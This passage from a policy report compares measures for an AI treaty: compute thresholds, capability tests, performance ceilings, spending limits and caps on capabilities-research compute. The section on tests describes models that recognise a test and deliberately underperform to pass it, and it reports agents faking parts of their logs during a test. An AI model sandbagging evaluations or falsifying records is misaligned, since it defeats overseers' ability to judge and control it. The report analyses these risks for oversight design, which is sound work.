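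AI Futures Project would eventually limit risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. That is not a strict limit, since it compounds to about 11% a year. The group considers this the ideal system, but warns that risk assessment is subjective and so leaves room for government malice or incompetence. Rival states would also have trouble agreeing on whether a model's monthly risk was 0.5% or 2%.

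A model that recognises a test can pass it by deliberately underperforming. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the models submitted are dangerous, that tests catch 90% of dangerous models that don't underperform, and that no harmless model fails. A model that passes then has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the tests half the time and always underperform when they do, the tests catch only 45% of them, and the chance rises to 5.8%. If they always recognise the tests, the chance is 10%, the same as before testing. The problem probably gets worse as models improve, because a more capable model is more likely to recognise a test.

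Testers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or train the model on the dangerous task to bring out ability it might hide. OpenAI used such training when it assessed gpt-oss, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside experts reviewed drafts of the assessment. The training can show what a model can do, but not how it will behave when it believes nobody is watching. Testers may also miss some of what a model does during a test. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

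A treaty would also require each side to let the other side's experts, or neutral ones, test its best models. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels of assurance. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. In January 2026, the paper estimated that specialised organisations together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier safety evaluation. It reported no known outside testing of Chinese models before release, and noted that laws on both sides restrict foreign access to data and technology.

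### Performance relative to the best models

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Both definitions cover a model that performs well enough, however little compute it took to train, so better algorithms do not weaken them.

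Both definitions are meant to identify the leading models. They would work badly as the basis for a ban while AI keeps improving, because the threshold would rise each year and a model banned this year would be legal the next.

Under a general halt, however, the line would stop rising. Once the best existing model had been in wide use for a year, the Forum's definition would cover only new models that outperformed it. This fixed ceiling on ability would suit MIRI's aims fairly well, since MIRI accepts existing models and wants to prevent more dangerous ones. A student model that only matched its teacher would be legal. The ceiling would also hold as algorithms improved, unlike a compute threshold tied to the largest run.

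The ceiling still has the timing problem of any test. It also gives developers a reason to score badly, which is much easier than scoring well. They could teach a model to give wrong answers on the benchmarks, or leave out general knowledge to lower its average while keeping the skills that AI research needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a model trained on specialized data can be dangerous in one field and still do poorly on general benchmarks. ESM3 and Evo 2 would score far below the ceiling.

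### Rules for whole companies

Regulators often set thresholds for organisations instead of products. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of American banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which regulators treat as "systemically important" and supervise more strictly. A treaty could similarly restrict any organisation above a certain size, or forbid anyone to spend more than a set amount on AI research.

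A limit on single training runs leaves out much of what a developer spends on research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Half the bill would pay for more than 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume. Yet McCandlish says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each. Anthropic may pay quite different prices, but the gap is so large that most of its research compute must have gone into work other than the final runs for released models, such as experiments and unreleased models.

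Inspectors could know a company's planned spending in advance, because it has to budget before it trains, and financial auditors already check company accounts. But spending is an even cruder guide to danger than training compute. A spending limit would treat a company that spends billions on safe products the same as one that spends billions on automating AI research, and it would miss a small company that distils a strong model. A rival state would have little reason to trust a military laboratory's accounts. Companies could also evade the limit by splitting up or paying a partner to do the research.

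Inflation and cheaper chips would change what a limit on training cost allows. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a training cost threshold of $100 million. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* observes that the cost threshold effectively raises the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. That helps a law meant to spare small companies, but a ban based on cost would permit larger training runs every year.

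### A cap on capabilities research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Their system has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type and number of chips, the time, and the code or data involved.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else.
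3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with any of these. The cap would therefore restrict much of what a limit on training runs misses. In the proposal's invented example, the cap reduces capabilities research from 64% of a company's compute to about 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and other research rises from 4% to 11%.

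In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway progress driven by AI that does AI research) by a year. They expect a year to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

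The delay might be about a year because compute for AI is growing so fast, about 4.1-fold a year in Kumar and Manning's projection. If a company's compute grows at that rate, 15% of next year's total equals about 62% of this year's, almost the 64% that the company in the example used for capabilities research before the cap. Under the cap, that research would always have about as much compute as it would have had a year earlier without the cap. A halt lasting decades would need a cap that keeps falling, or one on the amount of compute instead of the share.

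The effect on research speed is less certain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Cutting the compute share from 64% to 15% would slow progress to about 52% of its original speed if labour stayed the same. But AI systems now do some of that labour, and they need chips too. If all the labour fell in proportion to compute, progress would slow to 23% of its original speed.

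In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) questions whether slowing capabilities research is the best way to reduce risk. In his economic model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point. The result depends on how productive he assumes safety research to be. Moving compute from customers also would not serve a treaty meant to delay new capabilities, because in his model only taking compute from capabilities research delays them.

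A company could cheat most easily by exploiting the definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They note that counting everything a company does would be simpler and harder to evade, but would leave no protected room for safety research or serving customers. In August, AI Futures Project suggested requiring companies to devote at least 25% of their compute to safety research and publish nearly all the code and results, so that they would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety work.

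A company could also do its research on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports 15% might really be at 21%, or 40% more research than the cap allows. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) likewise calls resource limits easy to measure but "fairly easy to game".

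A share is also awkward between rival states. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If both sides kept to 15%, American capabilities research would still have nine times as much compute, and China would have reason to object. A limit on single training runs would at least be the same for everyone.

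### The measures side by side

| Measure | Known before the model exists? | Can a rival state check it? | How closely does it follow danger? | How can a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, with access to chips and code | Loosely, and less so as methods improve | Better data, distillation, more inference |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | No | Only by testing the other side's models | Closely, for the dangers that the tests cover | The developer or the model holds back |
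| Performance relative to the best models | No | Only by testing the other side's models | Fairly closely for general models, poorly for specialised ones | Scoring badly on purpose |
| Company size or research spending | Yes | Only if it trusts the accounts | Very loosely | Splitting the company, using partners |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | Yes, but for the company, not the model | Only by examining most of the company's work | Follows the speed of progress, not the danger of a model | Relabelling research, using outside chips |

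None of the alternatives is better than training compute on all four requirements. That includes a limit on pretraining loss, because a developer may be able to meet it without making the model less capable.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more hopeful assessment of allocation, listing it with the amount of compute among the things that inspectors can check today or in the near future. But counting chips and seeing which jobs they run is much easier than deciding whether an experiment serves safety or capabilities.

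### Combining measures

The usual hybrid, which LawAI recommends, uses compute as a first screen and then runs capability tests on models above a compute threshold. Whether it suits a ban depends on how the two parts are combined. Suppose a compute limit misses 20% of dangerous models and blocks 40% of harmless ones, while tests miss 30% and block 5%, and the errors are independent.

| A model is forbidden if it | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models blocked |
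|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the compute limit | 20% | 40% |
| Fails the tests | 30% | 5% |
| Exceeds the limit and fails the tests | 44% | 2% |
| Exceeds the limit or fails the tests | 6% | 43% |

The usual hybrid corresponds to the third row. It spares nearly all harmless models, as a domestic regulator would want, but misses more dangerous ones than either measure alone. A ban meant to prevent something irreversible needs the rule in the last row. The MIRI draft comes close to that rule because it forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP and lets inspectors pause smaller runs that show worrying abilities. In practice, such a rule would miss more than 6% of dangerous models, because the two measures miss some of the same ones. For example, a specialised biological model can be below the compute limit and also outside the range of the tests.

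Another hybrid sets a lower compute limit for models with extra post-training. Ord suggests this for reasoning models, and Pistillo and Villalobos suggest it for distilled ones. As part of a ban, the lower limit fails for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can add the post-training later.

Compute limits can also go together with limits on research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only training runs creates a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that nobody has used yet. Developers would use them all at once when large runs resumed, and spies could steal them in the meantime. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* identifies the opposite danger in AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, which pauses software progress while the stock of chips grows. If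 the agreement broke down, those chips would speed up the intelligence explosion.

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year during a two-year halt on large runs, each operation would be nine times as productive by the end, and about 17 times as many operations would be available. Effective compute would therefore jump 150-fold on the day the halt ended. This supports the MIRI draft's decision to restrict research and chip production along with training, even though those restrictions are the hardest to enforce.

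Another hybrid, from AI Futures Project, would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find such a delay about as good as a cap on research compute, or slightly worse. They would ideally have both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the delay has more lasting benefits. IFP, an American think tank, would have companies move compute and staff away from risky automated research only once that research crossed a threshold set in advance. This plan avoids unnecessary delay, but it depends on someone measuring the danger in time.

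### One model under three rules

Suppose a company plans a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the finished model would outperform every existing model on general benchmarks and do very well on hacking tests.

The MIRI limit forbids the run because it would use eight times the allowed compute, so nobody trains the model or finds out how it would have scored.

A ban could instead cap performance at the level of the best existing model. This would forbid any more capable model, but not until someone had built and tested it. A model that hid its ability during testing would stay legal.

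**The 15% cap** allows the run, whatever the model's test results, as long as the company has enough room in its research compute budget. At 40% of peak speed, the run takes about 5.6 million H100-hours. A company with 500,000 H100s could use 75,000 of them for capabilities research and finish in about three days. A company with 10,000 H100s could use only 1,500 and would need five months.

A law that tested only models above 10^25 FLOP would miss this one altogether, unless a regulator could designate it separately.

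If a better method produced the same model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the MIRI draft would allow the run with inspectors' approval, but the performance ceiling would still forbid the model. If the larger run instead produced a mediocre model, the MIRI limit would block the run needlessly, while the ceiling would allow the model. The ceiling works better in both cases if the tests are reliable and the risk of letting the model exist during testing is acceptable.

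The defenders' best argument is that every rival measure that tracks danger more closely is either available only after training or requires inspectors to look much deeper into a company's work. Lifland adds that nearly all of these measures still need reliable records of compute, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break any rule.

The critics' best point is that an easily checked number is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Inspectors could correctly confirm that every training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP even though one of those runs produced a model more capable than any the treaty was meant to prevent. Defenders can add a list of approved algorithms, restrictions on research, and tests during smaller runs, as the MIRI draft does. But inspectors would then have to read code, interview researchers and judge what models can do, so a compute limit that tracks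 danger well enough to support a ban loses much of its advantage in simplicity.
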